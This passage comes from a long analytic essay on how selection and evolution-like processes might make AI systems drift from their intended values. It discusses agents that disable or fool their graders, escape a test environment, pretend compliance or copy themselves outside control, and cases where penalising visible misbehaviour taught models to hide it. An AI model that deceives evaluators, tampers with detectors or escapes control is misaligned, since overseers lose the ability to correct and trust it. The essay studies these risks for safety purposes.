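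The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism and discuss the destruction of humanity. The forum was far from closed, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed system. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

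Li also used the timing of posts to estimate whether agents were acting on their own, since an autonomous agent checks the forum at regular intervals. Among 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six most famous episodes started with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, and Li found no relation between it and signs of human influence in the posts' content. But the security flaw alone rules out using Moltbook as an example of isolation.

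The same problem affects *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts moved away from the personalities their owners had given them. This looks like learning from social rewards, but some of the change could have come from owners who enjoyed the attention and prompted their agents to post again.

### How much of this was selection

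The experiments differ in what varied and what passed from one stage to the next.

| Experiment | What varied | What carried over | What selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | self-copying programs | copied code | success at being copied |
| Avida | self-copying programs | copied code | copying speed and Ofria's test |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | versions of an agent | edited code | the detector's score |
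| Workflow search (Shao and colleagues) | workflows | edited workflow | success on coding tasks |
| Audience training (El and Zou) | messages from one model | the model's weights | a simulated audience |
| Collusion game (Han and colleagues) | choices of eight agents | a shared history | imitation of what paid |
| Tool use after easy problems (Han and colleagues) | one agent's choices | its own history | no selection between agents |
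| Personal assistants (Das and colleagues) | one agent's rules, memory or tools | its own changes | no selection between agents |

Only the first four cases have all the parts of evolution, with variants that inherit from parents and compete to be copied or kept. Audience training is selection in the sense of the Price equation, applied to one model's possible messages, but it ran for only one pass through the training data. In each of the last two cases, a single agent learned from its own experience, which can change its values, or at least its behaviour, but there were no competing variants that could outnumber it.

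Tierra and Avida show what selection can do over many generations, in organisms far simpler than any language model. The language-model experiments use much more capable systems but cover few generations or none. None of them followed a large population of competing language-model agents through many rounds of copying and measured how safe each generation was. That case matters most for the theory of value drift, and the evidence for it has to come from combining the two kinds of experiment, whose results may not fit together well.

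Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, tools or weights. They think selecting updates for usefulness may gradually remove safety, because a useful update can lose the conditions that made it safe, but they do not claim that the two must conflict. They caution that successful attacks, and cases where a lesson causes harm in a new setting, do not show how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them.

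The survey classifies the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as a related failure of infrastructure, not as direct evidence that the agents had changed themselves for the worse. To estimate how often harmless learning leads to drift, researchers would need to use tasks that users actually set, run each agent beside a copy that doesn't learn, and count the cases where learning made the agent safer. Das and colleagues ran unchanged copies for comparison, but they found their tasks by searching for failures.

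## Who controls reproduction

Suppose one version of an AI programming assistant restarts itself after people switch it off. In a breeder setting, where humans control copying, engineers who notice this will probably delete that version. In an ecosystem setting, where humans don't control copying, it will outlast the versions that stay off. Both settings have variation, inheritance and selection, but the covariance between restarting and fitness, which is the first term of the Price equation, is negative in the breeder setting and positive in the ecosystem setting.

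Companies decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw, much as breeders decide which animals reproduce. But Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition takes much of this choice away from companies.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave as sufficient for natural selection. The members of a population vary, they differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit some of that difference. Hendrycks applies these to AI and adds two premises of his own:

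1. AI systems vary, because many developers build them and users give them different goals and limits.
2. Later systems keep features of earlier ones, since companies copy designs that work.
3. Some systems spread more widely than others.
4. Competition weakens the safety measures that might override this selection, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it produces cooperation will be missing between AIs and people.

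He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. To support the fourth, Hendrycks describes a company that at first checks its AI's advertisements carefully. After a year without mistakes, it drops the checks and asks the AI for whole campaigns. Companies may then give AIs bank accounts and the power to hire staff, and those that hold back lose out to rivals. Once AIs run the development of new AIs, he expects generations to pass in minutes and the original designers' intentions to stop mattering.

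His main example for the fifth premise compares an AI that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second AI has more options, so he expects it to do better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a law earns 10 units and that the authorities catch one breach in 20. A fine of 100 units leaves an average gain of 5 per breach, but a fine of 300 leaves an average loss of 5, so an AI that calculates correctly will obey. The second AI therefore never does worse, provided it judges the odds well and nobody pays extra for an AI that reliably obeys. Customers and insurers might well pay extra, so the advantage depends on how buyers and courts behave.

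The word "selfish" is also used in two senses. Hendrycks uses it for AIs with no motivation to cooperate with humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, uses it for any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense, such as a tendency to help people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. An AI could help in this way simply because its makers asked it to, so evidence that AIs are becoming selfish in this broad sense is not evidence that they have selfish motives.

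### The reply from domestication

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this example to argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. In their view, he shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, which covers breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks says that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both fit the same abstract description, but think the difference determines which traits spread.

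They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. A population can therefore meet the minimal conditions for Darwinian evolution and still differ greatly from wild animals.

| Dimension | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | mostly small, undirected changes | planned changes, sometimes large redesigns |
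| Inheritance | from one or two parents | from many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | no foresight | people with purposes |

Only the last row directly concerns selfishness, and Boudry and Friederich consider it the most important. Planned changes and borrowing between companies make AI development less Darwinian, but they don't make it safer. If companies copy one another's methods, a harmful trait can spread to rival systems instead of staying in one line of descent. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AIs able to pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design would evolve faster than organisms that must wait for useful mutations.

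The usual test of domestication is whether humans control an animal's reproduction. House cats only partly pass it, since most choose their own mates. Current AI is domesticated by this test, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI weapons for lethality, just as people have bred some dogs for viciousness.

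Hendrycks could answer that competition forces breeders to choose traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, exposed security failures at the airline Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well.

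These examples show that competition does not always erode safety. They are weaker evidence about AI because selectors can act only on the faults they detect, as in Eicher's simulation. An air crash is public and investigators can usually find its cause, but customers may keep using an AI that subtly misleads them.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that deceptive alignment can't explain how selfishness evolved, because an AI hiding selfish aims must already be selfish. But selection can favour organisms that pass a test even if they have no prior motive to deceive, as it did among Ofria's organisms in Avida. Ofria controlled which organisms reproduced and still needed better measurements to get the result he wanted, so controlling reproduction is not enough when the selector's test is poor.

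Their paper leaves out Omohundro's argument that a planner would preserve itself as a means to almost any goal. If he is right, AIs could resist shutdown without having evolved by blind selection.

### Breeding for intelligence

The terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" come from *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller and Szathmáry are biologists and Steels is an AI researcher. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and warn that such systems may soon emerge. Unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim that dangerous Darwinian evolution has already begun.

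In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their main objection to comparing AI with domestic animals. Farmers select for traits such as fur or milk, which don't affect their control over the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at opening gates, but an AI that is better at solving problems may also be better at getting around restrictions.

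Boudry replies that for decades people have selected chess programs for strength, and that programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for self-preservation has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

This answers a different objection. Müller and colleagues ask whether people could control a highly capable AI, and Boudry asks whether the AI would want to escape. Chess programs provide little evidence about either question, because they can't represent their operators or act outside the game. But Müller and colleagues understate what breeders have done. People selected dogs for obedience, and Belyaev selected foxes for tameness, so breeders can select for controllability directly. AI developers could do the same if they could measure controllability in systems that may be cleverer than the people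 testing them.

Müller and colleagues argue that some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine because it improves its own ability to write code. Boudry points out that humans wrote the benchmarks that determine which versions reproduce. He is right that this is breeding, although one version disabled the detector used to score it.

They also ask whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry calls this overblown because the virus's lineage had undergone selection in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled AI's reproduction. But he thinks some AIs will plausibly go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

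AIs that choose and design their own successors don't fit well into either blind or domesticated evolution. Boudry and Friederich say that such evolution would not be blind, because the AIs would use foresight. It would not be domesticated either, since no human would control it. Whether people benefited would depend on the AIs' goals, which can't be predicted from whether selection is blind or deliberate.

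### Rare failures and precaution

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal by its visible traits. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures.

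Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If copies of the system then handle 100 million requests, the expected number of failures is about 100. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and that assumes the tests resemble real use and the system doesn't behave differently when tested.

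In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may have to select AI without understanding it, but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a dog that turns vicious harms the people near it, whereas a hidden fault in an AI model is present in every copy and can appear in all of them at once.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without human intervention. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could make an ecosystem possible.

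They then appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures. They add that when experts consider the collapse of society a possible outcome, the only acceptable course is to address the risks according to the worst of the possible outcomes experts identify. This goes further than the declaration, because the term "cost-effective" requires some attention to costs.

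Boudry objects that precaution can do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which he says prolonged deadly air pollution from fossil fuels, and the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused more often. He acknowledges the case for treating irreversible catastrophes differently, but doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies people to predict what AIs will want. He still supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

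### What each disagreement is about

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is competition between AI companies natural selection? | definition | saying whether the term includes breeding |
| Do many separate users count as breeders? | definition | saying whether anyone must control the combined result |
| Do more capable AIs become harder to control? | fact | measuring control as capability rises |
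| How close are current AIs to surviving without human help? | fact | agreed thresholds and independent tests |
| Could defenders contain feral AIs? | fact | evidence from cases closer than computer viruses |
| How strict should rules be before the facts are clear? | action | comparing the costs of acting too early and too late |

The dispute over deception is partly about definition and partly about fact. Boudry defines deception as sending false information for the sender's own survival or reproduction. He says that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kinds of stories people write and fooling anyone has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. But he also says that AI companies retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later releases. If so, a model's influence on later versions depends on whether the company catches it deceiving,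 which gives undetected deception an advantage over detected deception. This advantage doesn't depend on how deception is defined, but nobody has shown how strong it is in real AI development.

It is hard to say how close AI is to an ecosystem because neither side has given a threshold. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a further letter to PNAS, makes this criticism and proposes assessing how easily a whole system could evolve, including the software around the model.

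### Three hard cases

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and share the result. Müller and colleagues say that when so many people copy and select models, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dog breeds, which thousands of people shaped without a central plan. He adds that AIs should be less likely to all develop the same selfish traits when the people selecting them want different things.

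His argument works for traits on which users disagree, but most users may want some of the same things, such as fewer refusals. Suppose that 99% of a model's copies respect a safety limit and double every month, while the other 1% lack the limit and triple because they accept more tasks. The copies without the limit will be the majority after 12 months. Users select every copy, as breeders do, but none of them chose this outcome or controls the whole population, and the original developer can't recall the files.

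A company that keeps whichever chatbot holds users' attention longest controls reproduction and can stop at any time. Boudry compares it to a tobacco company that makes cigarettes more addictive, where the harm comes from a human desire for profit. That describes the company well, but users also help select the chatbots. Boudry and Friederich say in their earlier paper that ideas evolve relatively blindly when people copy them without much reflection, and that such ideas can work against people's interests, for example through addiction. By that standard, users who return to a chatbot out of habit are closer to an ecosystem than to breeders, although the company could still change its selection criterion, which nobody can do in an ecosystem.

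Computer viruses copy themselves without their victims' permission, so they are already feral in one sense. But Boudry and Friederich note that most don't mutate, so they can't evolve by themselves. People write new ones when defenders block the old ones. Boudry is reassured that decades of this arms race have not led to a catastrophe. But a feral AI that could rewrite itself would not need people to write new versions, so the record of computer viruses is a weak guide to how it would fare. It would probably need far more computing power than a virus, though, which might make it easier to find.

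Imperfect attempts to remove a feral AI could make the problem worse. Müller and colleagues compare such attempts to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees, though he expects a continuing contest in which well-behaved AIs help the defenders.

A reader of Boudry's post adds that feral dogs differ from wolves. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they keep many of the traits breeders selected, including a readiness to lick people instead of biting them. An AI that escaped human control would likewise start with the traits its developers had selected, and the danger would depend partly on how long those traits lasted.

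### Alignment after control ends

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, draft dated 18 November 2026) models how long such traits would last. It follows lineages of AI copies through cycles of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year. In every cycle, a copy takes either an aligned action, which serves humans and uses up a share c of the resources it could have used to reproduce, or a self-directed action, which puts all of those resources into reproduction. Copies inherit their probability of choosing the aligned action.

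While humans control deployment, they allow fewer offspring to copies they judge to be self-directed. Besides self-directed and compliant copies, the model includes copies that give up some offspring to appear aligned and copies that give up some to reproduce outside human control. In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces a copy's offspring by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%. Humans misjudge one in ten of the self-directed and compliant copies but never catch the pretenders. The table shows each type's relative growth per cycle.

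| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant copies are the fittest type only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty reduces fitness less than avoiding it would. A harsher one makes pretenders fitter than compliant copies, because some compliant copies are penalised by mistake. If that never happened, there would be no upper limit in this example. But if pretending reduced fitness less than complying, no penalty could make compliant copies the fittest.

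Once deployment penalties disappear, selection depends on how humans treat AIs from then on. If humans help aligned and self-directed copies equally, alignment only reduces how much a copy reproduces. If this reduction, c, is 5% per cycle and a human generation lasts 50 cycles, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed copies falls to about 8% (0.95^50) of its starting value in one generation.

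This decline can be hard to notice at first. If 99% of copies are fully aligned when control ends and the rest are fully self-directed, 88% will still be aligned after 50 cycles, 37% after 100, and 4% after 150. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, which include many partly aligned types, populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles to settle near their long-run level. People who checked the AIs a few years after giving up control could easily conclude that alignment would last.

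Alignment can persist if it continues to bring a reproductive advantage. Humans could reward aligned copies with computing power or money. If B is the reward as a share of a copy's normal reproduction, and s is the probability that humans treat a copy correctly, selection favours full alignment when

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If c is 10% and judgement is right 95% of the time, the reward has to be at least 11% of normal reproduction. If judgement is right only 60% of the time, the reward has to be at least 50%.

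Even without rewards, some alignment can survive as insurance. In a fraction p of cycles, a shock such as a hardware failure hits every copy in a lineage, and humans restore the copies they judge to be aligned. Selection then favours an aligned share of

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

where a is the lineage's ability to restore itself and h is the ability of humans to restore it. If the result is negative, the share is zero. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second accounts for help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake, and the third for lineages that can recover without humans. If shocks occur in 2% of cycles and alignment costs 10%, the formula gives these shares:

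| Accuracy of human judgement (s) | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to humans' (a/h) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

Insurance alone therefore sustains little alignment when shocks are rare, and none once AIs become moderately self-reliant. Alignment also weakens as the number of AIs grows, if they must share a limited amount of human help. Humans may also stop judging AIs, because judging takes effort and even those who don't do it share the benefit. Lo and Zhao model this as selection between inherited types of human, but treating it as a decision by governments and companies seems more realistic.

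Partial alignment may not be enough for humans to survive. In the model, AIs' self-directed activity harms human population growth, and the harm increases as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If AIs can't recover from shocks without human help, they can't drive the human population to zero, because fewer humans means less help recovering and eventually fewer AIs. Boudry similarly finds it reassuring that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In the model, that protection can disappear once AIs can grow without people.

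Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of how often shocks would occur, how much of a disadvantage alignment would be or how accurately people would judge it. The AIs in their model follow inherited probabilities and can't plan, whereas a deceptively aligned system could change its behaviour as soon as the penalties ended, before selection had any effect.

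## What can be done to align a system produced by search

A developer who finds a system by search can still choose what to score, where to test, what to vary, how long to run the search and who may copy the result. Each choice gives the developer some influence over the system's values, but only as far as the developer can measure the system's behaviour or understand how it works. These methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them.

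### Putting the desired values into the score

The most direct measure is to reward the values themselves. In the earlier example with three types of system, the disloyal type's fitness was 0.2 higher than the loyal type's, so a loyalty bonus of more than 0.2 would make the loyal type the fittest. If disloyal systems can look half loyal and so earn half the bonus, the bonus has to exceed 0.4, and if they can look fully loyal, no bonus is large enough.

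The best evidence for including safety in the selection score comes from animals. Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, and their descendants became tame. The evidence from AI is less direct. When Shao and colleagues ran a search that scored only success at programming, the winning workflow lost most of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. This shows that leaving safety out of the score can erode it, but not how much of that tendency the search would have preserved if the score had included safety.

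A bonus also lets a candidate make up for bad conduct with good results. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter method for self-evolving agents, in which an update's usefulness is estimated separately from whether it is allowed. An update that fails the second check is rejected, however useful it is. An update that passes has been shown only to satisfy the rules that people thought to include in the check.

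Even a perfect score does not show what a system's internal goal is. The robot whose goal was to sweep dusty floors did well on an exact measure of cleanliness, and a larger bonus for cleanliness would not have revealed that goal.

### Making cooperation pay

The developer can also change the environment so that cooperative systems do better. In Han and colleagues' game, for example, raising the number of colluders needed for a profit was enough to make collusion fall instead of rise.

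Lo and Zhao point out a difficulty with applying this to AIs that help people. Suppose helpful AIs spend 5% of their resources on work that makes everyone richer, and the extra wealth doubles the demand for every AI. All the AIs do better, but the helpful ones leave 5% fewer copies than their rivals in each cycle. After 20 cycles, the ratio of helpful AIs to rivals has fallen to 36% of its starting value. To favour helpfulness, people have to direct rewards to the AIs that helped, which requires telling them apart from their rivals.

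Judging compliance more accurately can do more than punishing more harshly. In the example from the previous section, penalties above 56% made pretending to comply more successful than complying, because people wrongly penalised one in ten compliant copies. If they wrongly penalised only one in twenty, compliance would be the fittest response at every penalty above 11%, according to Lo and Zhao's formula. The rewards also need to be in place before people give up control over copying, because the share of aligned types falls during any gap and may take a long time to recover.

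This measure depends on cooperation continuing to be rewarded. A planner that cooperates only for the reward will stop cooperating when the reward ends, and until then selection can't separate it from a system that likes cooperating.

### Alignment by Socialization

Developers often can't say in advance how a system should weigh its task against a rule of conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) asks whether an agent could learn this from the rewards people give, and how long it would retain what it learned.

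In their model, all the copies of an agent form a lineage. In each generation every copy faces the same situation, such as a request to share a confidential document. A share f of the copies completes the task and the rest follow the rule. People then reward one of the two actions, and it is the same action for every copy. Each copy that took it leaves m copies, while the others leave none. If people reward the task with probability p, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

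log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. The table shows the case where people reward the task 80% of the time and each successful copy leaves two copies.

| Share completing the task | Chance that one copy earns a reward | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 90% | 74% | 16% |
| 99% | 79% | −21% |
| 100% | 80% | dies out the first time people reward the rule |

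A single copy does best by always completing the task, but a lineage does best when some of its copies complete it and others don't, much as an investor spreads money across several assets. If people never reward the task, the fastest-growing lineage never does it.

An agent doesn't know p when it starts. It could use fixed weights for the value of the task and the importance of the rule, but Brennan and colleagues show that anyone can get such an agent to break the rule by making the task valuable enough. They simulated 144 situations, including some where people never rewarded breaking the rule, and calculated the best possible fixed weights. With those weights and a rule of importance 2.5, the agent breaks the rule 0.5% of the time when the task is worth 1, 29% when it is worth 3 and 78% when it is worth 4.

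The alternative is to count. For each situation, the agent records how often it has arisen (n) and how often people rewarded the task (k), and then completes the task with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β represent its disposition before any experience. If both are 1 and people have never rewarded the task in 139 occurrences, the probability is 1/141, or 0.7%, whatever the task is worth. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when the rewards reflect human judgements.

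Later training can undo the lesson. Suppose developers move the agent to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. The table shows how long the lesson lasts there when α and β are both 1.

| Times people rewarded the rule | Exposures until half the copies break the rule | Exposures until a watched copy has probably broken it once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

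A hundred times as much socialization makes the general disposition last a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes only about nine times as long to occur. If 100 copies of an agent run at once, at least one has probably broken the rule by the fourth exposure, even if the agent had 1,000 lessons beforehand. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience can lose its disposition within a few exposures, no matter how long it was socialized.

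Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. Networks that kept retraining on their whole history broke the rule only about 12% of the time, even after 21 exposures per situation to the task-only environment. Those that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures. Another network learned by reinforcement to repeat whatever had earned it a reward. When trained on its full history, it always followed the rule in situations where people never rewarded breaking it, even in the task-only environment. But when the task was worth twice as much as in any training situation, it broke the rule 69% of the time.

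A developer could instead prohibit an action outright. If people never reward the action, a prohibition prevents every violation, whereas an agent that starts with α and β at 1 averages 4.5 violations over 139 occurrences. If people do reward the action 5% of the time, a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 occurrences on average. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions when the designer is sure of the rule, and learning when the designer is unsure and no single violation would end the deployment.

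The main result holds only if every copy faces the same reward and the unrewarded copies leave no descendants. If each copy were instead rewarded by its own customer, the lineage would grow fastest by always taking the action that customers reward more often. The agent must also recognise which situation it is in, and people must observe its actions accurately. The model leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators or ask for clarification instead of choosing.

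Even when the conditions hold, the agent learns whatever behaviour people reward, including behaviour they reward by mistake. If evaluators mistakenly approve a harmful action one time in twenty, the learned policy ends up taking it one time in twenty. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment could socialise an agent towards bad behaviour just as effectively. They propose an experiment on a language model but have not run it, so the case for using this method on current AI is still theoretical.

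### Tests withheld from selection

A developer can keep some conditions out of the search and use them only to test the system that the search selects. Pelleriti and colleagues did this with hidden tests and found overfitting that did not show in the visible scores. But a system that passes every hidden test could still fail in many ways.

Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would still produce about 300 failures.

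The tests have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 tests are 100 slight variations on each of 100 scenarios, and the system treats all variations of a scenario alike, the developer has only 100 independent tests, and the limit is about 3 in 100.

The calculation also fails if the developer used the tests to choose the system. A candidate that fails an average of 3 tests in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 by luck. If the developer tries 20 such candidates and keeps any that pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Giving each candidate 20,000 fresh tests instead of 10,000 would reduce this to about 5%, so this kind of luck is easy to correct for. A search that reuses the same tests every generation is much harder to correct for, because it can build a system to suit them. In the extreme case, the winner contains the right answers to those 10,000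 tests and fails all others.

A test is no longer withheld once a developer uses its results to adjust the system and then reruns the test. New tests help only if they can detect the fault, and in Eicher's simulation, just changing the questions did not help.

A system that can recognise tests weakens the limit in another way. Suppose it recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 show how it behaves in use, so the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, passing all 10,000 places no limit on its failure rate in use. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as Ofria's organisms in Avida showed.

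Well-chosen tests can still find particular faults. To find out whether an agent will break a rule when a task is valuable enough, Brennan and colleagues suggest keeping the rule fixed and raising the task's value, including beyond the values used in training. Developers have to repeat tests on self-evolving agents, because a result applies only to the version tested. Chen and colleagues add that blocking a bad action once doesn't show that its cause has gone. A harmful lesson in the agent's memory may already have shaped other memories or tools, so developers need to let the agent resume learning and check whether the behaviour returns.

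### Looking inside, and selecting against a detector

Inspecting a system's internals could reveal a harmful goal before the system acts on it. Current interpretability tools explain only part of what a large model does, so failing to find such a goal is weak evidence that there isn't one. Developers would create a further danger by using the tools to decide which systems survive.

Suppose 100 systems in a population of 1,000 have a harmful goal, and a detector recognises 90 of them. The developer deletes those 90, which reduces the harmful share from 10% to 1.1%. But the remaining ten have the goal in a form the detector misses, and their copies inherit it. If the goal helps them leave 20% more copies than other systems, they will be the majority after 25 generations, and the detector will find none of them. If the developer had deleted nothing, harmful systems would have become the majority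 12 generations sooner, but the detector would still have recognised 90% of them, so the developer would have had a warning.

The example assumes that no new harmful forms appear. In a real search, changes to the systems would keep producing them, and selection would favour the ones that the detector misses.

Experiments have produced this kind of concealment. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection on a detector's score similarly favoured an agent that had disabled the detector.

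OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, is weaker evidence because it shows that capable agents may attack their evaluators, but not that selection made them do it. Brennan and colleagues report that, according to an independent investigation, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The intended way to complete the task was closed for 30% to 40% of the targets. The investigators also recorded refusals and restraint, and they did not establish how the agents came to behave this way.

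The detectors in these cases read written reasoning or logs. A detector that reads a network's internal activity may be harder to fool, but training against its findings would create the same selection pressure to evade it.

A developer can avoid most of the danger by keeping one good detector of harmful systems out of the search and using it only on finished systems. Suppose half of all training runs produce a harmful system, and the detector misses one in ten of those but never flags a harmless one. If the developer discards every flagged system, only about 9% of the rest will be harmful. This works because the training did not depend on the detector. If the developer instead kept adjusting the training until the detector flagged nothing, its miss rate could rise well above one in ten. This method therefore requires a developer who is willing to discard an expensive system and start again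 with a different method of training.

### Searching for programs that people can read

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by searching for short programs instead of network weights. People could debug Google's job-scheduling function and catch a cheating version of the Darwin Gödel Machine because they could read the code.

This works even when an opaque model proposes the programs, as long as the developer deploys only the readable program. But the developer needs an exact statement of what the program should do, which exists for multiplying matrices but not for giving good advice.

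Nobody has found a short, readable program with general intelligence, so for now this measure suits the components of an AI system better than the whole.

### Selecting less

Developers could also run fewer generations or select less strongly, so that values have less opportunity to drift and candidates have less opportunity to exploit the score. In the earlier example, stopping after five generations instead of twenty would have preserved much of the population's loyalty.

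Weakening selection doesn't help if the search runs for longer. A disloyal type with a 20% advantage outnumbers the loyal type 38 to 1 after 20 generations, and one with a 10% advantage outnumbers it 45 to 1 after 40. Eicher's simulation gave a similar result. When selection is very weak, neutral drift also determines more of the outcome.

Selecting less also lowers quality. In the earlier example of a test with a correlation of 0.8, the top half of candidates average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in what the developer wants, while the top 1% average 2.1. Their test scores are inflated, but the top 1% are still much better. Mild selection is worth this loss mainly when the highest scores are likely to come from cheating. A developer who starts with a capable trained model loses less quality, because the search has less left to do.

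### Keeping copying under human control

In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) considered how to control physical robots that can build altered copies of themselves. Such robots could do harm without human-level intelligence. For example, they might multiply until they used up local energy or materials, or cut up car tyres because their task required rubber.

Eiben and colleagues' main proposal is a reproduction centre, the only place where new robots can be made. Its staff could examine each robot's design file before building it, test the robot before releasing it, limit the number made each day, and shut the centre down to stop evolution altogether. They also suggest using simulations to predict where evolution is heading, though accurate prediction was not possible at the time, and giving robots safe values, such as no desire to reproduce outside the centre.

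Because the robots keep changing, each control could fail in later generations.

| How robots might escape control | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| They find a way to reproduce outside the centre | Control the supply of an ingredient they need |
| They stop reporting what they do | Build in a recorder like an aircraft's |
| Mutations remove their safe values | Check every new robot for those values |

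Robots might also evolve features that people find lovable, such as big eyes. People might then give these robots extra energy or hesitate to switch them off, which would help them reproduce. None of the engineering measures in the table would prevent this.

Software is harder to confine because people can copy it without a factory. The closest equivalent to a scarce ingredient is probably the computing power required to run a large model.

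*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend keeping AI reproduction under central human control that is "absolute and complete". They argue that anything less selects for the ability to escape. They also warn that an AI could cause harm without being cleverer than people, as the rabies virus does by manipulating the animals it infects.

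Perfect control may already be impossible for models that anyone can download, but imperfect control can still help by reducing the number of variants that might escape. Suppose one unauthorised copy in a million can evade every control. Ten million copies would include about ten that can, while 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including any. Once a variant escapes, however, the same controls will not stop its descendants.

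Rana and Singh want regulators to have a way of deciding when a system needs such controls. They propose assessing five properties:

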